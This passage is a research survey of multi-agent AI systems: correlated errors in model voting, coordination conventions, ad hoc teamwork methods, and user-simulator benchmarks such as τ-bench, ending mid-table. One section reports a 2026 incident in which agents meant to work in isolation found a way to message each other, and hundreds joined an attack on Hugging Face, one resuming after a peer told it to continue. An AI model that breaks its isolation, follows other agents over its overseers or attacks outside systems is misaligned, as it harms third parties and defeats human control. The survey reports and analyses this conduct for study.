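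n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The result cannot exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many such models vote. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the sample deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

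A vote suffers most when agents that fail on the same question also choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined this in the published answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore share a larger proportion of their mistakes, even though they make fewer.

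*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With these shared errors, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Voting can't solve these problems, and neither can any other method that picks one of the models' answers. The average correlation between models doesn't reveal this limit. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on only 2.3% of problems. The true rate of shared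 failure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.0–8.1%, but a designer can estimate it in advance by running the candidate models on questions with known answers.

Copies of one model share even more failures. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same model. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across many answers. But the study found that a model's wrong votes often concentrate on one answer, and further samples then reinforce it. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

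The table applies the formula above to groups of five agents.

| Source | Agents compared | Error correlation | Independent votes that five agents are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Different model families | 0.08 | 3.8 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven companies | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Chen | 15 models, pairs from different families | 0.38–0.46 | 1.8–2.0 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three companies' models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
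| *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* | Repeated answers from one model | 0.53–0.97 | 1.0–1.6 |

The tasks differ, so the rows are not a fair ranking of the groups. Patel and colleagues' figure is still far below the others, and they do not explain how they measured it.

### The same choice at the same moment

Similar agents can also cause trouble when none of them has made a mistake. Anthropic had 30 agents, all running on the same model, start work on a computer game at the same time. Each had to name a branch, a separate line of work within the project's shared code, and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated game in which players could cooperate or betray one another, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

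In another experiment, agents had jobs to run on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Asking often is a sensible plan for a single agent, but it blocks the queue when every agent does it. The agents' similarity may not fully explain this, since agents running on different models would have had the same incentive. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

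Simple rules could prevent both kinds of collision. If every agent had to put its own identifier in its branch names, no two agents would use the same name. Thirty agents that each ask 30 times per second send 900 requests per second. If each asked once a minute, starting at a random moment, the system would receive one request every two seconds on average. Similarly, in computer networks, a sender that fails to get through waits for a random time before trying again. The operator can also limit how many requests each agent sends.

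Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on such conventions, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and motives and on the model's willingness to cooperate. Being able to communicate is not enough by itself. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could have shared their plans.

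### Following the others

Agents that start with different views can still come to share an error by copying one another. Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn, and each can see the earlier answers. Each would be right 90% of the time by itself. It gives its own answer unless one side is already two votes ahead, in which case it follows that side. Once either side leads by two, every later agent adds to the lead. The chance that the wrong side gets there first is

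0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.2%,

and it stays there however many agents take part. Eleven agents that answered separately and then voted would err only 0.03% of the time. Copying an apparent majority is reasonable for each agent, but it means that the later votes contain no new information.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that agents can copy each other's behavior as well as their answers. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test, intending them to work in isolation. Some found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, for the Cooperative AI Foundation) describes an agent that cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*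 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board while the attack was growing soon joined it, partly out of a general inclination to help their peers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent paused because it doubted it had permission, then resumed after another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. Some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

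It is unclear how much of the participation came from imitation. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat on the test, so their peers' conduct may have helped justify something they were inclined to do anyway. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals, and Anderson could not establish how much alignment training they had received. The agents' behavior also had shared causes, since a single research model was behind most of the activity and 93% of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Isolating the effect of imitation would require giving the same agents the same tasks without letting them see one another's messages.

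For ordinary questions, a group can limit copying by collecting every agent's answer before any agent sees the others'. The separate answers can still be put to a vote even if a later discussion goes wrong. Agents can also still explain their answers to each other afterward, and explanations helped the groups in Gao's staffing task agree. It is harder to stop agents from copying each other's behavior this way, because agents that work together have to see some of what the others do. Anderson recommends that any model monitoring a group come from a different family than the agents, so that whatever misleads them is less likely to mislead the monitor. OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

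### What variety buys and what it costs

Using models from different families reduces shared errors only slightly. In Chen's tests on a mixture of subjects, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a set of harder questions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports one comparison in which the correlation was higher across families (0.60) than within them (0.48), though the two sets of pairs also differed in model size.

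Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a lower correlation may not help much. If two agents accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two agents each accept 20% of false claims. They would both accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors were independent, 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% at 0.26. If the second agent in the less correlated pair accepted 25% of false claims instead of 20%, the joint rate would rise to 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit of the lower correlation.

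Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, which are averages within and across families, using classifiers that read each model's judgment from its internal activations. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% when the partner came from another family. With a different type of classifier, the same change raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than their family.

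A mixed group may also have to include weaker models, which can make the majority vote less accurate than the best agent alone, even when all errors are independent. If one agent errs 5% of the time and two others err 15% of the time, their majority errs 3.5% of the time, so the weaker agents help. If those two err 20% of the time, the majority errs 5.6% of the time, which is worse than using the first agent alone.

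Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tried every combination of three models from pools of 20 to 30. A majority vote beat the best of the three in 9.95% of combinations on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions that required combining several documents. Yet in every combination, one of the other models correctly answered a question that the best one missed. Comparing the vote with the best model is a strict test, because a designer may not know in advance which model is best. Many of the combinations also mixed strong models with much weaker ones. When Chen compared groups of similar quality, a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model.

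A designer can stop one model family from dominating a group's votes. Suppose four of seven agents run on versions of the same model and the other three come from three different families. If the four share a mistake, it wins an ordinary vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that interpret images, has each family vote internally and then cast a single vote, so the four agents would together have one of four votes. According to its analysis, this helps when the families differ in size and each is right more than half the time, but makes no difference when all the families are the same size.

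Designers can also change how many votes a decision requires. *State-dependent error correlations* chose this number using measured error correlations, which reduced losses from wrong decisions by about 16% compared with a simple majority. Choosing it as if errors were independent gave a 13% reduction, so most of the gain came from abandoning the simple majority. For groups that repeated a single model, the gain was only 2%.

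The evidence on varying the prompt or temperature is mixed. Patel and colleagues report that varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.18. Kohli's nine judges were still worth only two to two and a half votes under three versions of the prompt and two temperatures. No single version solved the problem, but this is weaker evidence about giving each judge a different prompt.

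Different prompts and models don't help if every agent reads the same misleading page. The travel service could instead have one agent read the guesthouse's terms, another read the booking confirmation and a third ask the guesthouse directly. Each source should be enough to answer the question alone. Otherwise the agents face a hidden-profile task, like the earlier choice between the guesthouse and the chain hotel. Using separate sources takes more work than adding copies, and the sources may still share an origin, for example if the guesthouse generates the confirmation from the same faulty terms.

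When no independent source exists, a service can detect some shared errors by asking each agent about a claim and its opposite. If two agents both accept "cancellation is free on 3 April" and "cancellation is not free on 3 April", they have accepted the same false claim, and the service can detect this without knowing which claim is false. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of written answers, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The method misses errors when both agents accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of agents that are right.

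## Working with partners the agent has not met

Agents that vote can work separately, but most teams have to coordinate their actions. Agents that learn to coordinate with one partner often fail with another. Suppose a flight agent tells a traveller which airport exit to wait at, and a taxi agent tells the driver where to stop. The north and south exits are equally good, and the agents can't message each other. Each agent receives a reward of 1 if they choose the same exit and 0 if they don't.

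In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and repeats those that bring more reward. At first both agents choose at random. If the taxi agent happens to choose north 52% of the time, the flight agent earns 0.52 on average by choosing north and 0.48 by choosing south, so it shifts toward north. That makes north more rewarding for the taxi agent too, and eventually both always choose it. Another pair may settle on south in the same way. Each pair scores 1 when its agents stay together, but if the flight agent from one training run is paired with the taxi agent from another, they have an even chance of choosing the same exit. If a task involved ten such arbitrary choices and all of them had to match, two agents trained separately would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

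Training an agent with copies of itself, known as self-play, has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) explains why self-play works less well for teams. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help an agent that prepared for a perfect opponent. In the paper's example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, an agent that relies on a perfect partner loses points when the partner makes a mistake, and in the paper's example it expects 8 points and gets 1.

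### Two versions of the problem

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) set the challenge of building an agent that can work well with teammates it has never met, which they call ad hoc teamwork. They compare it to strangers in a foreign park rushing to help an injured cyclist. Everyone wants the same outcome, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they may not share a language. The agent's designer controls only that agent and can't improve its teammates.

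They also proposed a way to compare two candidates for such a role:

1. Draw a task at random, along with a team that can already do it to a minimum standard.
2. Remove one member of the team at random.
3. Put the first candidate in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second.
4. Repeat with other tasks and teams, and choose the candidate with the higher total.

How well an agent works with unfamiliar partners depends on which partners it gets. A hotel agent that does well with five flight agents from one company may do badly with flight agents from another.

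Zero-shot coordination is a narrower problem, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) defined in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Several designers build agents separately, and the agents must cooperate without time to learn about one another. The designers can agree in advance on a training method but not on a strategy. Self-driving cars from different manufacturers face a similar problem when they meet at a junction. In ad hoc teamwork, by contrast, the agent can usually learn about its teammates as they work, but they may be badly designed or unable to adapt.

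Three remedies date from 2019 to 2021. The researchers trained small neural networks from scratch on a single game, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later work still builds on the methods.

### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and serve as many onion soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a model that predicts what a person will do next, and the other half to build a simulated person for testing. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the first model as its partner.

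Agents trained by self-play scored very well with themselves and much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the human model did considerably better with the stand-in. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in two. Its advantage was smaller than with the stand-in, probably because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. A user simulator, a language model that plays the human user in a test, could also fail to adapt the way people do.

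The self-play agents' habits resembled the choice of exit. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots and waited there for soup while the person filled the other. In another they acted as if everyone would circulate in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

The human model behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so it may have helped simply by exposing its partner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues considered this alternative explanation but thought it unlikely, partly because training with a population of agents had not solved the problem. However, the agents in that population had trained with one another, which encourages them to adopt the same conventions.

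### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, needs no human data. If J(π₁, π₂) is the average reward when two agents follow strategies π₁ and π₂, self-play looks for the pair of strategies that makes J as large as possible. Other-Play instead maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping north and south. In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game during training, so a convention such as "always go north" stops working.

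With only two identical exits, Other-Play can't do better than an even chance. If the traveller and driver can also meet at a café, which takes longer and is worth 0.9, Other-Play chooses the café. Its reward differs from that of the exits, so no relabelling can confuse it with one of them, and any two agents trained this way score 0.9. Self-play agents choose an exit because it is worth 1, and they average 0.5 with strangers. Hu and colleagues used a version with ten levers, nine worth 1 and one worth 0.9, where strangers trained by self-play would average 0.11.

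They also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and can give only limited hints. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. The extra task in the table was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained agents |
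|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods scored about 24 with the training partner, so those scores did not reveal the problem. The extra task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, apparently because it led agents to act on what they knew about the cards instead of on private signals.

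Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with other agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. An agent can therefore score well with unfamiliar agents of the same design and still score badly with people.

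Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on labels the designer has identified as interchangeable. One Hanabi agent got around the relabelling of colors by using a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes another difficulty, using a game in which two agents choose between two levers twice. If their first choices match, it is optimal under Other-Play for both to repeat their choice or for both to switch, but if one repeats and the other switches, their second choices will not match.

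### Practising with bad partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an agent with a varied set of partners, using a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, which gave the agents different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end of training, for a total of 96 partners. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. The partners did not learn during this second stage, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

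The researchers measured how many soups the agents delivered in Overcooked with three kinds of partner that were not used in training. They compared the full method with versions that used only fully trained partners.

| Test partner | Full method | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
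| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Including untrained and half-trained partners in training more than doubled the number of deliveries when the agent was paired with the model of human play. They also helped when it was paired with untrained agents, which is less surprising because the full method had included similar agents in training. Varying the network designs helped when all the training partners were fully trained, but did not improve the full method.

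In a study where 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human model. People also preferred it to all the others. This gives some support to the explanation that Carroll and colleagues doubted, since training with varied partners worked better than training with a model that imitates people. The comparison was somewhat uneven because Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen for their human models. They suggest that combining the two approaches might work better still.

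All 32 partners were trained to maximise the same score, but people may have other goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper recommends adding partners with such preferences to the training pool, even if their choices lower the score.

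Another approach is to train partners to adopt deliberately incompatible conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained this way, called CoMeDi, with 25 people. In one kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to score higher than an expert human partner. However, people did not always follow a recognisable convention. Of 5,000 situations the agent encountered with them, only 47% clearly matched a convention in the training pool.

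### Adversaries in training

A pool of partners contains only the failures that its designer thought to include. Worst-case training instead uses reinforcement learning to search for the behavior that does the most damage. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed how damaging such behavior can be in competitive games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The researchers trained an adversarial blocker that could observe the runner's actions but not its internal workings. This blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions without ever standing up, and won 86% of the time.

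The adversary succeeded by confusing the runner. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games. But this defence weakened the runner against an ordinary blocker, whose share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. Retraining the runner against the adversary protected it from that adversary only, and the researchers could train a new adversary that beat the retrained runner in a different way.

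In a cooperative game, this kind of training can also fail because the adversary can sabotage the game. A taxi agent trained to minimise the flight agent's reward can send the driver to neither exit, so the flight agent always scores 0 and learns nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by requiring the adversary's strategy to be the best response to some possible partner. The taxi agent then has to choose north or south, since refusing both exits is never the best response. If the flight agent always chooses north, the taxi agent chooses south, and the flight agent learns not to depend on a single convention.

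To enforce this rule, Lauffer and colleagues train the adversary to earn as much reward as it can with a second partner, called a manipulator. The manipulator steers the adversary toward sensible habits that clash with those of the agent under attack. In an Overcooked kitchen, a self-play agent scored 240 when paired with itself and 4.6 when paired with an adversary trained this way. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but the adversary moved counterclockwise. When the researchers trained agents to cope with such partners, the agents did better with unfamiliar partners in several Overcooked kitchens. CoMeDi agents in the same study had learned to block the plates when they met an agent with a different convention. This sabotage makes conventions look more incompatible than they are.

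An adversary can also be a free-rider that pursues its own reward. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained cooperative agents against free-riders that kept adapting. These agents scored about 1.2–1.5 on the paper's measure of exploitation, where values near 1 mean that a free-rider gains little, compared with 1.8–2.2 for agents trained against free-riders with fixed behavior. A lone free-rider did more damage than a coalition of them, because coalitions left less cooperation to exploit.

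### What it costs to expect the worst

Suppose a flight agent and a hotel agent from different companies can offer a discounted package. If both commit to it, each earns €10. An agent that commits alone earns nothing, and one that sells its own product separately earns €6 whatever the other does. An agent that prepares for the worst partner always sells separately, which costs it €4 per sale when its partner always commits.

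If the partner commits with probability q, joining the package earns 10q on average, so it is worth doing when q is above 0.6. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, show that an agent that dislikes uncertain rewards needs more trust before it cooperates. For example, suppose the agent subtracts half a standard deviation from the average reward. It then joins only if

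10q − 0.5 × 10√(q(1 − q)) ≥ 6,

which requires q to be at least 0.8. With partners that commit 75% of the time, the cautious agent sells separately and earns €6, although joining would earn €7.50 on average.

Agents that are still learning can lose cooperation even when both would prefer it. A partner that is trying out different actions will sometimes fail to commit, and if the agent takes this as a lasting change, it may stop cooperating for good. Ganguly and colleagues' remedy is to make the agent learn more slowly when its partner is unpredictable. If p is its estimate of how often the partner cooperates, it multiplies each learning step by

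1 / (1 + βp(1 − p)),

where β sets the strength of the effect. With β = 4, it takes half-sized steps when p = 0.5 and 84% steps when p = 0.95. They report that agents using this method kept cooperating almost all the time with very erratic partners, but that it failed when partners changed their behavior too drastically.

An agent can also avoid much of the cost of caution by working out what kind of partner it has. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, treat this as a game with hidden types. Before each game, chance decides whether every agent is cooperative or one of them is Byzantine, and the others aren't told. Let θ be this hidden assignment, p(θ) its probability, π the cooperative agents' strategy and π̂ the adversary's. If V(π, π̂, θ) is the resulting reward, earlier methods in effect looked for the strategy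 π that maximises

Σ p(θ) min V(π, π̂, θ),

where the sum covers every possible assignment and the minimum is over the adversary's strategies. The probabilities p(θ) stay fixed, however the other agents behave. Li, Guo and colleagues replace them with p(θ | H), the probabilities given the history H of what the agent has seen and done so far.

In the package example, suppose half of all partners are faulty and never commit. With the fixed probabilities, joining is worth only €5, so the agent sells separately even after a partner has committed many times. If the agent updates the probabilities, one commitment shows that the partner isn't faulty, and the agent can earn €10 from then on.

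Li, Guo and colleagues trained a network to estimate the hidden types and tested the method in a simple two-player game, a foraging task and a small StarCraft battle. With no adversary, the method did about as well as ordinary cooperative training. Against an adversary trained to do as much damage as possible, it did about as well as a version that knew the true types. Its average reward across several kinds of disturbance was 25% higher than the other methods' in StarCraft and about 6% higher in the two simpler games.

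An agent can therefore prepare for bad partners without performing worse with good ones, if it can tell them apart in time. But the theory guarantees an advantage over fixed probabilities only in the long run. In a travel service, the first large payment may come before the agent has learned much about its partner. The method also assumes that there is at most one adversary, which stays the same throughout the game.

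### Larger tasks and language-model agents

A much larger study suggests that robustness to one kind of disturbance often doesn't carry over to another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 simulated experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids. The simulations used the dynamics of real robots or data from real road and power networks. Agents that coped when every agent's actions were slightly disturbed could still fail when a single agent received false observations. Good performance in undisturbed conditions predicted robustness to mild disturbances, but less so to severe ones.

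In 9 of the 18 tasks, routine training settings, such as the learning rate, affected the results more than the choice of training algorithm did. Better settings improved robustness by 35% on average. A new method can therefore look more robust than an old one because its designers tuned it more carefully. The study did not test unfamiliar partners, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the gains in Overcooked and Hanabi would hold in larger tasks.

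Language-model agents have two advantages over the agents in those games. They can ask a partner which exit it prefers, and they have learned from human writing which options people tend to find obvious. If one exit is called "Main Entrance" and the other "Gate 4B", two strangers may both choose the first without communicating. The tendency to choose the same option, which made Anthropic's agents collide over branch names, would help here. But those agents all ran on the same model, and agents on different models may not find the same option obvious.

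*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) notes that earlier research on ad hoc teamwork usually allowed no direct communication, or only a fixed set of signals. Its benchmark tests whether language-model agents have learned to work with strangers by letting them talk freely without shared training or an agreed protocol. Even fluent agents can fail at this because they may interpret the same message differently.

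An agent may also do better if it tries to infer what its partner intends. *ReCollab* (2025), which uses language models to identify a teammate's type, credits an earlier system called ProAgent with strong gains on cooperative benchmarks. ProAgent anticipates a partner's needs and adapts to them. But the benefit depends on the inference being right. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, a planning program did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly wrong. Track records had a similar weakness in Zhou, Song and colleagues' tests.

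Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected different agents deliberately, so there is little evidence from actual use. Designers can still run Stone and colleagues' comparison on language-model agents without retraining them. For the travel service, this would mean replacing the usual hotel agent with ones from other companies and measuring how many trips still succeed. Strouse and colleagues' results suggest that the pool should include older, weaker agents as well as the best ones.

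## Users who are unclear, impatient or not entitled to ask

A designer can replace or retrain a hotel agent but has to accept users as they are. Users also know things that no agent can look up, such as which of two trips they meant, so agents sometimes have to ask.

### Tests with a simulated user

Thousands of test conversations with paid volunteers would be expensive, so researchers usually let a user simulator play the customer. The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra released in June 2024. Each task works as follows:

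1. The simulator receives private instructions that describe a customer, what the customer wants and what the customer knows. The agent receives a company policy, such as the conditions for a refund, and tools that read and change a database.
2. The two exchange messages, and the agent uses its tools along the way.
3. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final version. It also checks whether the agent gave the customer any facts that the task required.

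In the original test, the user could only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone support tasks in which the user can also act. The simulated user controls a mock phone and can check its status bar or turn off airplane mode. The agent can change the customer's account but not the phone, so it has to guide the user through part of the repair.

GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 34%, 42% and 49% of these tasks. When the researchers removed the user and gave the agent all the tools, success rates rose by about 20 percentage points, so agents often knew how to fix a phone but could not get someone else to do it. The mock phone also made the simulator more reliable, because the phone's state determined what the user could see. The simulator's critical error rate was 6% in these tasks, compared with 12% in the older retail ones.

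One attempt per task says little about reliability, because an agent may handle a request correctly once and fail the next time. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed eight times in a row about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes a Microsoft test that requires twenty successes in a row, which the same agent would achieve about 12% of the time.

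Averaged over many tasks, pass^k is usually higher than this formula predicts because some tasks are easier than others. If an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the other half, its average success rate and its pass^8 are both 50%, but the formula would give a pass^8 of 0.4%. On the original retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of first attempts and had a pass^8 of about 25%, compared with the formula's 2%. A large gap between pass^1 and pass^8 suggests that the agent can do some tasks but not reliably, while low scores on both suggest that there are tasks it can't do.

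Leading models now routinely exceed 80% on a first attempt at the airline, retail and telephone tasks, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. A newer set of banking tasks is harder because the agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents. When Sierra released it in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later raised these to 37.4% and 20.6%, and the testing company Artificial Analysis lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3% on a first attempt. Much of the remaining difficulty has little to do with the user, since the models available at launch reached only about 40% even when given the right documents.

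### How closely simulated users resemble people

The choice of user simulator can change a score as much as the choice of agent. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one GPT-5.5 agent with seven simulators on 375 tasks. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the retail tasks.

The simulators often broke their own instructions, most commonly by giving information before the agent asked for it. One opened the conversation with a name and phone number. Giving information early hardly changed the success rate, but in successful conversations it saved the agent about one tool call on average. An agent can therefore pass such a test without showing that it knows what to ask. Another simulator reported that it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

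People are harder for agents to serve than most simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose user simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

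The people wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o as a simulator. They wrote polite messages in 15% of their turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. They also gave fewer details at once and complained more openly. When the researchers described such habits in a simulator's prompt, some of its behavior became more lifelike, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

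In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulations both overestimated and underestimated how often an agent succeeded with real users. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of US participants. On tasks where it had failed all five, it succeeded with 30.8%.

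Part of this second gap is probably statistical, because the researchers used the same five runs to group the tasks and to make the comparison with people. A task that succeeds one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs and being placed in the group with a simulated success rate of zero.

The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded with 50.6% of US participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 or over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. Tests with simulated users who all write in the same style can't reveal such gaps.

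However, the participants in both studies were playing fictional customers, and some failures may have come from misreading their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Real customers can also be vague or mistaken, but they aren't working from instructions they could misread. Tests with people may therefore underestimate how well agents serve real customers, while tests with most simulators probably overestimate it.

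In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, people also disagreed with the program that scored the conversations. Of the conversations that the program counted as failures, people judged 70.6% successful, and they judged a third of its successes to be failures or only partly successful. Both people and the program can be wrong, because a customer can't see whether a refund reached the database, and the program may reject a different but acceptable solution.

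### Four kinds of difficult user

A test can also make the simulator difficult in a controlled way, which is a form of fault injection applied to the user. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, chose four kinds of behavior from marketing research and records of people's conversations with chatbots:

- Requests for unavailable services, such as a window seat when the booking system can't reserve specific seats.
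- Digressions into unrelated topics, followed by a complaint if the agent ignores them.
- Impatience, in the form of insults, threats or demands to hurry. The simulator may lose its temper when the agent reports a failure, or when it hasn't finished despite having all the information. An outburst becomes more likely each time this happens.
- Incomplete messages, which are either very brief, such as "Book train, 2", or break off in the middle of a sentence.

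The simulator kept track of what it had told the agent, and the researchers reran any conversation in which the simulator left out necessary information. Agents that failed therefore had the information they needed but got the result wrong or ran out of time.

The researchers used 89 scenarios from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about booking restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains, and 157 from τ-bench. Each of the five models attempted every scenario four times, with a limit of 30 steps per conversation. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

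| Test | Model | Cooperative user | Unavailable services | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
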